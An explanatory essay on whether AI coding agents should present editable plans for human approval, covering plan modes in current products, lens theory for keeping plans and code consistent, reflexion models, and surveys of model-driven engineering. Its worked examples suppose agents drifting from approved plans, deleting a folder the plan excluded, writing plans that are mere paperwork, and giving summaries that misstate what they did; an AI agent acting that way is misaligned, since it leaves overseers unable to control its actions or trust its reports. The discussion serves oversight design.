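# Should AI agents show an editable plan before they act?

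## What an editable plan is and what it is meant to do

An AI agent is a language model (an AI system that writes text) that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as editing files, running commands or browsing the web. Many agents can first write a plan that lists their proposed steps. A person reads the plan, changes anything that looks wrong and approves it before the agent acts. Several makers of coding agents offer this feature, usually called "plan mode", and some present it as a way for people to keep control. For that to work, people have to catch mistakes by reading the plan, and the agent then has to follow it.

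### The agent loop

Most agents today run some version of the loop described in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose name joins "reasoning" and "acting". At each time step t, the agent receives an observation o_t and takes an action a_t. Its context, c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t), contains all earlier observations and actions plus the current observation, and a policy π(a_t | c_t) gives the probability of each possible next action. *ReAct* also lets the agent produce free text from the space of language L, which expands its options from the ordinary actions A, such as a search or a click, to Â = A ∪ L. The paper calls such a text a thought. A thought â_t changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation, but it is added to the context, c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t), where it can influence later choices.

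In the loop, the agent writes its plans as thoughts. It uses them to split a goal into parts, track progress and change course when something goes wrong, much as a cook who finds no salt might use soy sauce instead. With PaLM-540B, a Google language model of that time, adding thoughts modestly improved accuracy on the fact-checking benchmark Fever, from 58.9 per cent for an agent that only acted to 60.9 per cent. Yao and colleagues also noticed that a person could correct the agent midway by editing its thoughts, which makes them a simple form of editable plan.

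The notation also shows a limit of this kind of plan, which is only part of the text in c_t. The policy depends on every later observation and error message as well, and nothing in the formula gives the plan priority over them or the rest of the text.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes the same loop, in which an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs human input. In one example, an agent is filing travel receipts when the expense system flags a hotel charge. The agent asks whether it may fetch the expense policy, then updates its plan with what it finds. Because agents are designed to revise their plans as they work, an agent that departs from its first plan has not necessarily made a mistake.

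An agent's language model runs inside a harness, the software and instructions that supply its context, give it tools and can block its requests. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes the full system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the language model, H the harness, E the environment, and U the user or institution that delegates the task. An *advisory plan* is only text in M's context, so nothing outside the language model makes the agent follow it. An *enforced plan* is one that ordinary software in H uses to decide which steps run, or to block steps outside the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compares the two experimentally. In one condition, labelled "declared but unenforced", the agent receives its own plan as context and then works through the usual loop. In another, fixed software reads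 which kind of plan the agent chose and hands the task to a program that controls the order of work.

### Forms of plan in current products

The simplest editable plan is a list of steps in a chat window. Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files, writes its plan as a sequence of instructions in everyday language. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes by message, and must press "Accept" or type "accept" before work begins. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) also considered writing the plan as a Python program, which can express far more, with branches and loops, but which fewer users can read. They chose everyday language and added a separate mechanism that asks for approval of high-stakes actions during the work.

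Most coding agents offer a plan mode. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent reads files and runs exploratory commands, then writes a plan and presents it. According to the documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, the user can open the plan in a text editor with Ctrl+G, send the agent back to keep planning, or approve the plan. A sample plan in Anthropic's training material, for a web page where customers look up their claims, has four headings: the files that change, the order of work, the risks (another system accepts only 50 requests per second, so the page must store results), and the proof that the work succeeded. xAI's coding tool has a similar mode, and its settings for approving actions automatically do not skip the plan review. *Plan Mode*, the help page for JetBrains' agent Junie, describes the plan as a living design document that can change when the requirements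 change within a session.

Claude Code's plan mode makes the agent wait for approval but does not enforce the contents of the plan. *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), a blog post by the programmer Armin Ronacher, examined the implementation as of December 2025. The plan was an unstructured text file. The agent still had its file-editing tools, and only repeated reminders in the prompt told it not to use them. According to the current documentation, Claude Code now blocks edits until the user approves, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass all permission checks. Approval moves the session into a different permission mode, and the first option on the menu is normally one in which a second language model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Users who want the finished changes compared with the plan have to write the prompt for that review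 themselves, as Anthropic explains in its advice on best practices.

Larger plans can be spread over several files. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025), a survey of such tools by Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, defines a specification, or spec, as a structured document in natural language that sets out what software should do and guides a coding agent. Some teams write a spec for a single task and then discard it. Others keep it for later maintenance, and in the most ambitious version people edit only the spec and never the code. The coding tool Kiro produces three files for each feature: requirements with acceptance criteria (checkable conditions that the finished work must meet), a technical design, and a list of tasks (Kiro, *Specs*). OpenAI's lighter counterpart for its agent Codex is a purely advisory plan. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md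 for multi-hour problem solving* supplies a long prompt that tells the agent how to write and follow what it calls an ExecPlan, and notes that Codex has not been trained on the term.

In the last form, software executes the plan. In Claude Code's dynamic workflows, for example, the agent writes a JavaScript script, and a separate runtime carries it out, sending pieces of work to many agents at once. A person can read the script and run it again. Anthropic suggests these workflows for jobs such as a migration across 500 files. Kiro falls in between. Its software works out which tasks depend on which and runs them in that order, but within each task the agent still works from text. Real products mix advisory and enforced parts, so it is more useful to ask which parts of a plan the software enforces than to label the whole plan.

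### The case for plans, and three positions

Mozannar and colleagues make the most explicit case for joint planning. They argue that a user who puts in effort at the start should need less later and get a better result, for four reasons. The plan exposes ambiguity in the request before the agent has worked for minutes or hours on the wrong reading of it. It also lets people add what they know. For example, someone who wants a charger for a Surface laptop may know that only Microsoft's own site sells the official one, while the agent's plan starts at Amazon. In some domains, people are better planners than the agent. Finally, a user who has seen the plan can watch the agent less closely afterwards. The team then examined these hypotheses with simulated and real users.

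Unlike the other benefits, the last one, watching the agent less closely, is safe only if the agent does what the plan lists. If it doesn't, the plan has made oversight worse by giving the user a reason to look away. Clearing up an ambiguous request, by contrast, helps even if the agent later improvises over details.

One position is that agents should show a plan and ask for approval as standard. The best argument for this is that people stop reading approval requests when an agent asks before every action. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, calls this approval fatigue. Plan mode replaces dozens of small decisions with one about overall strategy, where Anthropic reports that users most want to exercise judgment. Anthropic gives no figures for this, and it sells the product. Vendors also make exceptions. Anthropic advises users to skip the plan when they could describe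 the change in one sentence, xAI exempts renames and obvious bug fixes, and Kiro has a quick version that writes all three files with no approval in between. On Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team subscriptions, Claude Code sessions in the terminal normally start in automatic mode, with the classifier as reviewer, and the user has to choose plan mode.

Another position accepts the plan but holds that it helps only if software enforces it. In the loop described above, an approved plan is still only text, and the agent may drift away from it through steps that each seem sensible on their own. The user then trusts a document that does not control the agent. But enforcement applies to bad plans as well as good ones. Oota and colleagues acknowledge this when they distinguish failure to follow a plan from faithful execution of an unsuitable one. A rigid plan also prevents the agent from adjusting as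 it works, and that ability is much of the reason for using an agent instead of a script.

The third position is that people should focus on acceptance criteria before the work, risky actions during it and results after it, rather than on the plan. Zhu and Cai argue that verification has to compare the observed state with the objective that the user delegated, and a plan is neither. In practice this means giving the agent a test it can run, asking for evidence such as test output, and using hooks, which are scripts that run at fixed points regardless of the language model's output. In Claude Code, a hook can stop the agent from finishing until a check passes, but the product overrides the hook after it blocks the agent eight times in a row.

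Doubts about readers support the same conclusion. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that users will go on approving plans they have not meaningfully reviewed, and cite research in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. They treat expert attention as scarce and want to reserve it for decisions that need human judgment. They do not reject plans, and much of their remedy is to make approval slower and more deliberate. Kellogg (2026), in *Plan Mode Is A Trap*, has a more practical complaint. In the interviews Kellogg had witnessed, people got absorbed in choosing technologies and left out what the agent did not know about their organisation. Böckeler would rather review code than the many documents some spec tools produce.

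However, checking results is sometimes too late, since a test that runs after a deletion can only confirm the loss. A reader may also notice something in a plan that nobody had thought to write a check for.

### Five conditions, and a worked example

The three positions disagree about which step in the same chain of events is likely to fail. Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its cloud storage and cut the monthly bill. One folder, exports-old, looks abandoned because nobody has opened it in two years, but it holds the finance department's only copies of seven years of invoices. The agent is about to delete it with the other stale folders, and an operations manager reviews the plan. The review will save the invoices only if five conditions hold. The probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the conditions above it hold.

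1. The plan discloses the step that matters. "Delete exports-old" does so, while "remove unused files" does not. Invented probability: 0.9.
2. The reader notices the fault. The manager has to know, or think to ask, that finance depends on the folder. Invented probability: 0.7.
3. The reader can express the correction. "Leave exports-old alone" is easy to type. "Keep whatever the auditors might want" is harder to turn into a step that an agent can follow. Invented probability: 0.9.
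4. Execution keeps to the corrected plan. Forty steps later the agent may run a command that deletes every folder with "old" in its name. Such a departure from the plan during the work is *implementation drift*. Invented probability: 0.8.
5. The plan stays true as work proceeds. If finance renames the folder that afternoon, the exception in the plan no longer points to anything. In software projects the same trouble goes by the name *spec decay*: the code changes later and the text does not. Invented probability: 0.9.

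The chance that the plan saves the invoices is the product of the five probabilities, 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.41. The plan is therefore more likely to fail than to save them, even though each probability is at least 0.7. Changing one probability at a time shows how much each could improve the overall chance.

| Change to the invented figures | Chance of saving the invoices |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
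| A tired reader notices the fault 3 times in 10 | 17% |
| Software makes execution follow the plan every time | 51% |
| The reader never misses the fault | 58% |
| Original figures, plus a separate check that stops 8 in 10 such deletions | 88% |

Perfect enforcement adds ten points because it fixes only one link in the chain, and the reader is still as likely to make a mistake. The separate check adds much more because it is outside the chain, so the invoices are lost only if both safeguards fail, which has a probability of 0.59 × 0.2 ≈ 0.12. One such check, the classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode, blocks mass deletion on cloud storage by default, according to Anthropic. But the 88 per cent chance of keeping the invoices assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, and they may not, because a folder that looks abandoned to the manager may look abandoned to a classifier too.

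The ranking of remedies depends entirely on the figures. With a careful reader and an erratic agent, enforcement would come out on top.

### An older attempt: model-driven engineering

Software developers struggled with the last two conditions long before language models could write code. *Model-driven engineering* (MDE) treats abstract descriptions of a program, called software models, as the main artefact and derives some or all of the code from them. Developers drew these descriptions in a notation such as UML, the Unified Modeling Language, or wrote them in a small special-purpose language, and a generator turned them into code. If somebody then fixed a bug directly in the code, the description became inaccurate unless someone updated it too. Developers call carrying changes in both directions the *round trip*. Böckeler, who worked on several such projects early in her career, judges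 that MDE was never widely adopted for business applications because it sat at an awkward level of abstraction and brought too much overhead. She argues that language models remove part of that overhead, since a spec no longer needs a rigid notation or a custom generator. But the same spec can yield different code on each run, and spec writers lose the tools that could check a formal description for gaps and contradictions. The parallel with plans is imperfect, because a plan for an hour's work need not stay accurate for years. MDE is still the longest available record of people trying to control a program through a description of it, and they had the advantage of generators that followed fixed rules.

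## The theory of keeping a plan and its results consistent

Database researchers, and later software engineers, studied how to keep two descriptions of the same thing consistent long before AI agents existed. When users edit a plan, they expect the code to reflect the edit and otherwise stay the same. The theory from this research makes that expectation precise and explains how an agent can carry out every step of a plan and still do something the user would have refused.

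### Why the round trip is hard

Sendall and Küster wrote in *Taming Model Round-Trip Engineering* (2004) that tools of the time handled the round trip only to a limited degree and that the general problem was very difficult.

Keeping a plan and its results consistent is easy as long as people edit only one of them. A tool can then replace its old output with a new one, as a compiler does when a programmer changes a program. Stevens (2008), in *A Landscape of Bidirectional Model Transformations*, notes that such a tool may even produce different outputs from the same input, provided people value them equally.

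The difficulty starts when people edit both the plan and its result. Suppose a tool generates the skeleton of a program from a UML class diagram, and a programmer then writes the working parts by hand. If somebody later changes the diagram, generating the skeleton again from the diagram alone would delete the programmer's work, so the tool has to read the existing code as well.

One solution would be to make the diagram and the code correspond one to one, so that a tool could rebuild either from the other. Stevens considered this much too restrictive for most practical situations, because the two would have to contain identical information. A plan like that would be as detailed as the code, so reading it would save no work.

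### Get, put and the two laws

Foster, Greenwald and colleagues (2007), in *Combinators for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations*, studied the case in which the description contains only part of the information in the original. They wanted to synchronise things like bookmarks and address books, which different programs store in different formats. Their solution is a pair of functions that they call a *lens*:

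- get(s) derives a description v from the source s. For a coding agent, s is the code and v is the plan.
- put(v, s) pushes an edited description v back into the old source s and returns a new source.

The put function needs the old source because the description leaves out some of the source's details. In one of their examples, the source is an address book with a phone number and a web address for each person, and the description has only the phone numbers. A user changes Pat's number, deletes Chris and adds Jo. The put function writes Pat's new number next to Pat's old web address, which it copies from the source. Jo has no web address in either place, so it fills in a default, google.com. An agent often has to fill in missing details too, because new code needs many that appear in neither the plan nor the old code.

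A lens is "well behaved" if it obeys two laws.

**PutGet:** get(put(v, s)) = v

**GetPut:** put(get(s), s) = s

PutGet means that if you push an edited plan into the code and then derive the plan again, you get the same plan back. GetPut means that if you derive the plan and push it back unedited, the code doesn't change.

Foster and colleagues apply the laws only where the functions return a result, so a put function that rejected every edit would break neither law. In practice they also want a lens to be *total*, or able to handle every edit a user might make.

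### A program with three settings

Take a program that fetches data from a server. It waits 30 seconds for a reply, tries again up to 3 times, and writes its logs in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. The plan contains only the timeout and the retry limit:

s = (30 seconds, 3 retries, JSON)

get(s) = (30 seconds, 3 retries)

A user now edits the plan to (10 seconds, 5 retries). The table shows four ways that put might carry out the edit and whether each obeys the laws in general.

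| What put does | Program after the edit | PutGet | GetPut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies both numbers and leaves the log format alone | 10 seconds, 5 retries, JSON | Holds | Holds |
| Copies the timeout but keeps the old retry limit | 10 seconds, 3 retries, JSON | Fails | Holds |
| Copies both numbers and always switches the logs to plain text | 10 seconds, 5 retries, plain text | Holds | Fails |
| Copies both numbers, and switches the logs to plain text only if the plan changed | 10 seconds, 5 retries, plain text | Holds | Holds |

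Keeping the old retry limit breaks PutGet because the user asked for 5 retries, but the plan derived from the new code has 3. Always switching the logs to plain text breaks GetPut because it changes the program even when the user has edited nothing. A monitoring program that reads the JSON logs would stop working, and comparing the old and new plans would show no difference.

The last row is more troubling because both laws hold, even though the edit leaves the program in exactly the same state as in the row above, with the same broken monitoring. GetPut protects the code only when nobody has edited the plan, so once the user changes a single number, neither law protects the log format.

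Foster and colleagues consider an optional third law, PutPut, which would catch this case. It requires two successive edits to have the same effect as the last edit alone. If the user lowers the timeout to 10 seconds and then changes it back to 30, the program has to return to its original state under PutPut, but the put function in the last row leaves the logs in plain text. They did not require PutPut because some of their most useful building blocks break it. PutPut would also rule out a harmless version number that goes up with every change.

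A more intuitive requirement is that `put` should make the smallest possible change. Cheney, Gibbons and colleagues examine this idea in *On principles of Least Change and Least Surprise for bidirectional transformations*. Applying it requires a way to measure the size of a change, and obvious measures, such as the number of lines changed, can mislead. Switching from JSON to plain text might take one line of code, while a harmless renaming might touch two hundred.

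### When both sides have changed

The plan and the code can also both change. Suppose the user lowers the timeout in the plan to 10 seconds, and a developer who has noticed a slow server raises it in the code to 60. Updating the code from the plan sets the timeout to 10 and overwrites the developer's fix, while deriving the plan from the code sets it to 60 and overwrites the user's edit. Both operations obey the laws, but the laws don't determine which number is right, because that depends on the server and on what the user wanted, and the formula includes neither.

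Edits can also conflict when people don't disagree. Suppose the user changes only the timeout, to 10 seconds, while the developer changes only the retry limit, from 3 to 5. The plan is now (10 seconds, 3 retries), which still has the old retry limit. A put function that copies both numbers will set the limit back to 3 and undo the developer's change.

Matsuda, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Lenses for Partially-Specified States (Extended Version)*, argue that this kind of problem arises because a finished description does not record what its editor meant to change. They add a symbol, Ω, for a value that an edit leaves open. The user's edit then becomes (10 seconds, Ω) and the developer's becomes (Ω, 5 retries), and the two merge into (10 seconds, 5 retries). If one person wants 10 seconds and the other wants 60, no merged value exists. Matsuda and colleagues consider this desirable because the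 software can then report a failure instead of silently choosing one of the values.

According to Stevens, the choice still has to be made either by the tool's programmer, who sets a rule in advance, or by the user, whom the tool asks. In some cases several repairs are possible and nobody can write a rule for which is best, but an automatic check that the two sides disagree may still be useful. An agent that notices a conflict halfway through its work could also ask the user, but it could instead pick one of the two numbers and continue. Plan approval does not prevent this, because the user approved the plan before the agent noticed the conflict.

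### What an approved plan leaves open

Conflicts aside, a plan leaves an agent a lot of freedom simply because it is shorter than the work it describes. Suppose a plan has five steps, and the agent can do each of them in three ways. "Remove the stale folders", for instance, could mean moving them to an archive, deleting them with a 30-day recovery period, or deleting them for good. The number of different executions is

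3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3⁵ = 243.

All 243 fit the plan. In the language of lenses, get returns the same v for each of them, so a reader who approves v has not chosen among them. If the reader would object to one of the three ways of doing each step, only 2⁵ = 32 of the 243 executions, or 13 per cent, contain nothing objectionable. That share is not the probability of an acceptable execution, because a competent agent does not pick at random and may well choose the sensible way nearly every time. If it does, the good result comes from the agent's judgment rather than from the approval.

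A more detailed plan leaves the agent fewer choices. If the plan fixes the method for two of the five steps, 27 executions remain, and if it fixes all five, only one does. A plan that detailed is close to being a program, and the reader has to check all of it. Most of the agent's freedom is also harmless, since few people care what an agent calls its variables. Freedom does no damage when the possible results are equally valuable to the people concerned, which is the same test Stevens applies to generators. But somebody has to know which choices matter before the agent makes them.

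Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer*, describe a hypothetical case where agents' implementation choices matter a great deal. A team asks its coding agents to make slow tools "asynchronous" without breaking the programs that use them. One agent makes each tool return a job number, which the caller can use to get the result later. Another changes the form of the call but still makes the caller wait. A third writes its part of the system to expect a message when the job is done. All three agents could truthfully tick off the same line in a plan, and each version can pass its own tests, but the versions fail together because they differ on when a call has finished.

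An accurate description of code can leave out information needed to rewrite it. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (Eghbali, Liu and Pradel, 2026) distinguishes a description that merely doesn't contradict the code from one that contains enough information to write the code again. In one example from its experiment, a four-line function has the comment "Soft breaks". The comment is accurate, but when a language model rewrote the function from the comment and the rest of the file, the new version inserted a line break directly and added a quotation mark inside quoted text. The original instead called another function and changed a setting that affects later formatting.

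Eghbali and colleagues took 238 Python functions from 12 projects, had a language model describe each one, hid the function's code, and asked the same model to write it again from the description and the surrounding file. They then ran the projects' tests. When the model wrote the description in one go, the new code matched the original's test results for 34.0 per cent of the functions. The share rose to 53.4 per cent with a method that compared the new code with the old and repaired the description, usually over several rounds. The best results came when the description could be no longer than the function itself, and the researchers suspect that longer descriptions confused the model.

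These percentages are weak evidence of how today's agents perform, because the experiment used a small language model from April 2025 that could not see the code an agent normally sees when it edits a program. The distinction between an accurate description and a complete one still applies. The repair method also relied on the language model to judge whether the two versions were equivalent, and its judgements that they were equivalent matched the test results only 66.4 per cent of the time.

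### Comparing a plan with what happened

One can compare a plan with its results and list the differences instead of forcing the two to agree. In *Software Reflexion Models*, Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995) developed a way to do this for large programs whose engineers had only a rough sketch of how the parts fit together.

The engineer starts by drawing the sketch, with boxes for the main parts of the program and arrows for the calls expected between them. A tool extracts the actual calls from the code. The engineer then writes a map that assigns files or functions to boxes, and another tool uses it to translate the extracted calls into arrows between boxes. If H is the set of arrows in the sketch and M the set of arrows found in the code, the result, called a *reflexion model*, has three parts:

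- convergences, H ∩ M, are arrows that appear in both;
- divergences, M \ H, are arrows in the code that the engineer did not expect;
- absences, H \ M, are arrows that the engineer expected and the tool did not find.

In one trial, a developer who knew how Unix systems usually manage memory applied the method to NetBSD, an unfamiliar version with about 250,000 lines of code. The tool extracted more than 15,000 calls, and a seven-line map covered the parts of interest. The comparison took twenty seconds. It confirmed some expectations, but the developer had expected the memory pager to call the file system, and the tool found calls only in the opposite direction. After looking into such divergences, the developer concluded that the file system contained optimisations that relied on information from the pager. The mistake was in the developer's sketch, not the code, so a person still has to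 decide which one to correct when the two differ.

People do not have to resolve every difference either. In *Extending and Managing Software Reflexion Models* (1997), the same team describes a Microsoft engineer who spent more than four weeks comparing a sketch of the Excel spreadsheet program with its code. By the end, the map had over 1,600 entries, but the engineer had left many differences unexamined, almost all in parts of the program irrelevant to the task.

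The method is easy to apply to agents. The plan replaces the sketch, the log of the agent's actions replaces the extracted calls, and the map assigns each action to a step of the plan. In the example of the company that wants to tidy its cloud storage, suppose the approved plan is to list the folders, delete the stale ones except exports-old, and email a report. The log shows that the agent listed the folders, deleted several of them, including exports-old, and changed who can read the rest. It didn't send an email. The comparison marks the change of permissions as a divergence and the missing email as an absence.

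The comparison catches the deletion of exports-old only if the map has a separate entry for that folder, and whoever writes the map has to think of adding one. If the map instead assigns every delete command to the step "delete the stale folders", the fatal command counts as a convergence. The comparison also leaves out any actions that the map doesn't cover. When Murphy and colleagues applied the method to the gcc compiler, the tool extracted 32,098 calls and references to shared data, and the comparison summarised 10,583 of them.

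Reflexion models also compare structure, not meaning. In the program with three settings, they could show that the network code calls the retry code, but not that it retries 3 times when the plan specifies 5. Even so, a list of unexpected actions is much shorter than a full log, and ordinary software can compute it without asking the agent what it did. *The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) builds on the idea to block code changes that no longer match the spec.

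### When a language model does the translating

Foster and colleagues designed a small programming language in which every expression defines both get and put, and proved that any program that passes its type checks obeys the laws. There is no such proof for a language model, which can also return different code from the same plan on different runs. In that case, put is not even a mathematical function.

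So when an agent rewrites code from a plan, it may change things nobody asked it to change. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation* (2026) documents a case much like the switched log format. A user asked a language model for Python code to send an HTML email through a proxy server, then asked it to correct the proxy connection. When the model reworked the code, it dropped the HTML and went back to plain text. The original request for HTML was in the same conversation, so having the requirement in writing was not enough to preserve it.

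In the opposite direction, an agent that finishes a task often writes a summary of what it did, which is an informal get. The summary may differ from the plan the user approved because the agent departed from the plan, or only because it describes the same work in other words. A summary that matches the plan does not prove that the agent followed it, since the language model still has the plan in its context and may repeat it without checking the code. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) tested language models on a stricter round trip, in which they had to work out what a piece of code produces and then reconstruct the input from the result. The models lost information and invented details.

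Even a perfect round trip can hide a mistake. Suppose the plan has a timeout of 10 seconds, and the agent writes "10" into a setting that the program reads as milliseconds. If the agent makes the same mistake when it summarises the code, it will report a timeout of 10 seconds. The summary matches the plan and PutGet appears to hold, but the program times out after 10 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues point out more generally that shared errors in the two directions can preserve a false claim, and they call for independent checks of correctness. Measuring how long the program actually waits would expose the mistake in this example.

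Some of what a plan contains can't be recovered from the code. A lens assumes that the description holds nothing that is missing from the source, but people also put reasons and prohibitions into plans. If the team with the slow tools considers finished-job messages and rejects them, the code won't contain any. An agent that later reads only the code can't tell whether the team rejected them or never thought of them, so it may add them. Stevens describes the common remedy of storing the extra information where users don't normally see it, such as in comments in the generated code. This works unless someone accidentally edits those comments or opens the file in a different tool.

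The theory does not predict how often any of this happens. For a language model, GetPut is best treated as the probability p that a pass over the code with an unedited plan leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. Small failure rates add up over a long project. If p were 0.98, an invented figure, and the passes were independent, the chance of 50 passes without an unrequested change would be 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. If p were 0.999, it would be about 0.95. The laws define what counts as a failure, but measuring p for a given agent requires watching it work, just as measuring how fast specs go out of date requires the histories of real projects.

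## Surveys and interviews on software modelling in industry

Between the late 1990s and 2016, researchers interviewed engineers, sent out questionnaires and searched public code to learn how companies used software models and what became of them. Some companies generated code from the model. In others, programmers wrote the code by hand and used the model as a blueprint or kept it as documentation. An advisory plan is more like the blueprint, and an enforced plan is more like a model used to generate code.

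### The Lancaster surveys and who answered them

The broadest evidence on model-driven engineering (MDE) comes from a group at Lancaster University. For *Empirical assessment of MDE in industry* (2011), Hutchinson, Whittle and colleagues spent twelve months collecting questionnaires and interviews on why organisations came to see MDE as a success or a failure. Atlee's lecture slides on the research, *CS 846* (2012), show that many questions came in pairs. One asked whether generating code was an important part of the productivity gain, and its partner asked whether fitting generated code into existing projects was a significant problem. More than 250 people judged how particular MDE activities affected productivity and maintenance, according to *Increasing productivity and maintainability through MDE* (2012), a blog post by the vendor LieberLieber.

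Whittle, Hutchinson and Rouncefield (2014), in *The State of Practice in Model-Driven Engineering*, reported 450 questionnaire responses and 22 interviews with people at 17 companies. The respondents split evenly among those still exploring MDE, those on their first MDE project and those with many years' experience. Developers made up 36 per cent and project managers 37 per cent. About half worked at companies where fewer than 100 people developed software.

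The team advertised the questionnaire on software engineering mailing lists and on the website of the Object Management Group, which manages the UML standard. They asked for people who had used MDE in industry, and most of the interviewees liked it. These answers can show how people use MDE and what they think makes it work, but not what share of companies use it or what share of attempts fail, because companies that gave up early had little reason to reply. Whittle and colleagues conclude that MDE is widespread, and their respondents did come from many industries, but 450 users could come from a small minority of firms.

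The group's papers also reuse many of the same interviews, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. For *Comparing and contrasting model-driven engineering at three large companies*, Burden, Heldal and Whittle (2014) conducted 25 interviews and observed people at work. Their study shares an author, Whittle, with the group's papers, and it broadly confirmed the earlier results except on how much control engineers felt they had and how well their skills and training suited MDE.

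### Small languages for parts of a system

Most respondents used MDE to model key parts of a system, and few generated a whole system with it. The companies that succeeded mostly modelled in a *domain-specific language*, a small notation for one narrow kind of task. In a language for printer menus, for example, a developer would list the screens and buttons, and a generator would write the code that displays them. A team could sometimes build such a language and its generator in two weeks. One project might need several of these languages, and someone then had to make them work together. Whittle and colleagues counted over 40 modelling languages and over 100 tools that respondents said they used regularly.

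One company used model-driven engineering (MDE) to generate large parts of a complex system. Its developers gradually sorted the system into simple parts, which they generated, and complex parts, which experienced programmers wrote by hand. This helped them understand the system's architecture much better. All the interviewees thought MDE made it easier to define an architecture explicitly, and Whittle and colleagues rank this benefit well above faster coding.

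Reported changes in productivity ranged from a 27 per cent loss to an 800 per cent gain, with most companies gaining 20 to 30 per cent. Training, reorganisation and the work of reading generated code could easily offset that gain. At one company, the cost of certifying code for government information systems rose eightfold because commercial generators produced inefficient code that was hard to read.

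A short calculation shows how little certification it takes to wipe out the gain. Suppose certification makes up a share c of a project's original cost and the rest of the work becomes 25 per cent more productive, the middle of the usual range. The new cost, as a fraction of the old, is

(1 − c)/1.25 + 8c = 0.8 + 7.2c.

This reaches 1 when c ≈ 0.028. If certification had taken more than about 3 per cent of the budget, the project would have cost more with the generator than without it.

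The clearest success was at a global printer manufacturer. When it adopted MDE, people in the company widely believed that software was delaying each new generation of printers. Ten years later, the company reported that software was no longer the bottleneck. Whittle and colleagues consider this typical of companies that persist with MDE, because those companies mainly want to do something they otherwise couldn't, rather than produce code more cheaply.

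### Tools and organisations

The Lancaster group also followed individual companies. Hutchinson, Rouncefield and Whittle (2011), in *Model-Driven Engineering Practices in Industry*, described three companies as they adopted MDE. Hutchinson, Whittle and Rouncefield (2014), in *Model-driven engineering practices in industry*, described four, of which three reported success. Those three had introduced MDE step by step, fitted it into the way they already worked and tied it to a clear business purpose. Atlee lists a rigid process, introducing MDE all at once, and commitment from only the managers or only the team among the signs of an unsuccessful adoption.

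One company made a commercial model-driven engineering (MDE) tool compulsory. The developers couldn't fit it to their way of working, so they hacked it, altered the generated code and worked around it when they had to. Software architects elsewhere said they sometimes made their models more complicated than necessary because their managers took a simple model as a sign of too little thought. A manager who judges an agent's plan by its length would also reward padding.

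Engineers often blame poor tools for the slow spread of model-driven engineering (MDE). Whittle, Hutchinson and colleagues examined that explanation in *Industrial adoption of model-driven engineering* (2013), using interviews with 39 professionals at 20 companies. For 19 of the interviews, two researchers marked each passage about tools and labelled it independently, agreeing on 161 of 187. They sorted the labels into technical, organisational and social factors, then checked the scheme against 20 new interviews. Ten of these were at Ericsson, in a unit that had used MDE since the late 1980s, and ten were at Volvo Cars, in a unit that had just started.

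Among the technical factors, the quality of generated code came up most often, in 8 of the 19 interviews. In a longer version of the study, *A Taxonomy of Tool-Related Issues Affecting the Adoption of Model-Driven Engineering*, the researchers warn that such counts show only what people happened to talk about. In a talk, Whittle and colleagues answered "yes and no" to the question in their own title, whether tools were really the problem. They found the tools complicated and unintuitive, but thought people and organisations were just as important. They based this judgement on reading transcripts, and no experiment compared companies given better tools with companies given better management.

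### Software models kept beside the code

The Lancaster group looked for people who used MDE. Petre (2013), in *UML in Practice*, instead asked software professionals in general whether they used UML. Over two years she interviewed people in 50 companies, counting one person per company. She found them through colleagues, meetings and mailing lists, in fields from banking to computer games. Their answers fell into five patterns.

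| Pattern | What people did with UML | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | Used other notations or none | 35 |
| Selective | Drew informal diagrams for as long as they helped | 11 |
| Code generation | Recorded a settled design and generated code from it | 3 |
| Retrofit | Drew diagrams afterwards because a client or manager wanted them | 1 |
| Wholehearted | Used UML throughout development, across the company | 0 |

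Petre does not offer these counts as estimates for the whole profession. If anything, she thinks her sample leans towards people with something to say about UML, which makes the 35 more striking. Two participants came from companies that had once committed to UML from the top down, but only pockets of use remained in both.

Many of the 35 had tried UML for a project or two and found that it added nothing to their existing methods. Several named consistency as an obstacle, because UML had no check that the diagrams agreed with one another. After a change to a large system, they had to go through all of them again. One person said you "need to use it all the way, in order to maintain sync". The selective users avoided the problem by keeping diagrams small and dropping them once they had served their purpose. They used diagrams to think through a design or discuss it, so the diagrams didn't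 need to match the code a year later.

People outside the development team also had trouble. Two interviewees had adopted UML because clients asked for it, and they called the experience disastrous. The clients refused to sign off the design because it was too detailed for them to understand, and signing without understanding it would not have been real approval.

In the retrofit cases, developers designed the software their own way and produced the UML once the design was stable, usually by giving the job to a junior team member. One person used certain diagrams mainly to please the auditors. A rule that every project must have a diagram therefore produced diagrams that had no influence on the work. An agent asked for a plan can likewise write one that has no influence on its work, if it has already settled on an approach or treats the plan as paperwork.

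Petre also reviewed earlier surveys. In a 2007 survey, Forward and Lethbridge asked 113 software practitioners about the problems of model-centred development. Sixty-eight per cent agreed that keeping the model up to date with the code was a problem, the highest share for any problem. Nugroho and Chaudron surveyed 80 professional developers who used UML and found that most UML descriptions were incomplete and concentrated on the complex or critical parts. Of these developers, 29 per cent said that difficulty in understanding the descriptions led to problems in the code often or very often, and another 64 per cent said it sometimes did.

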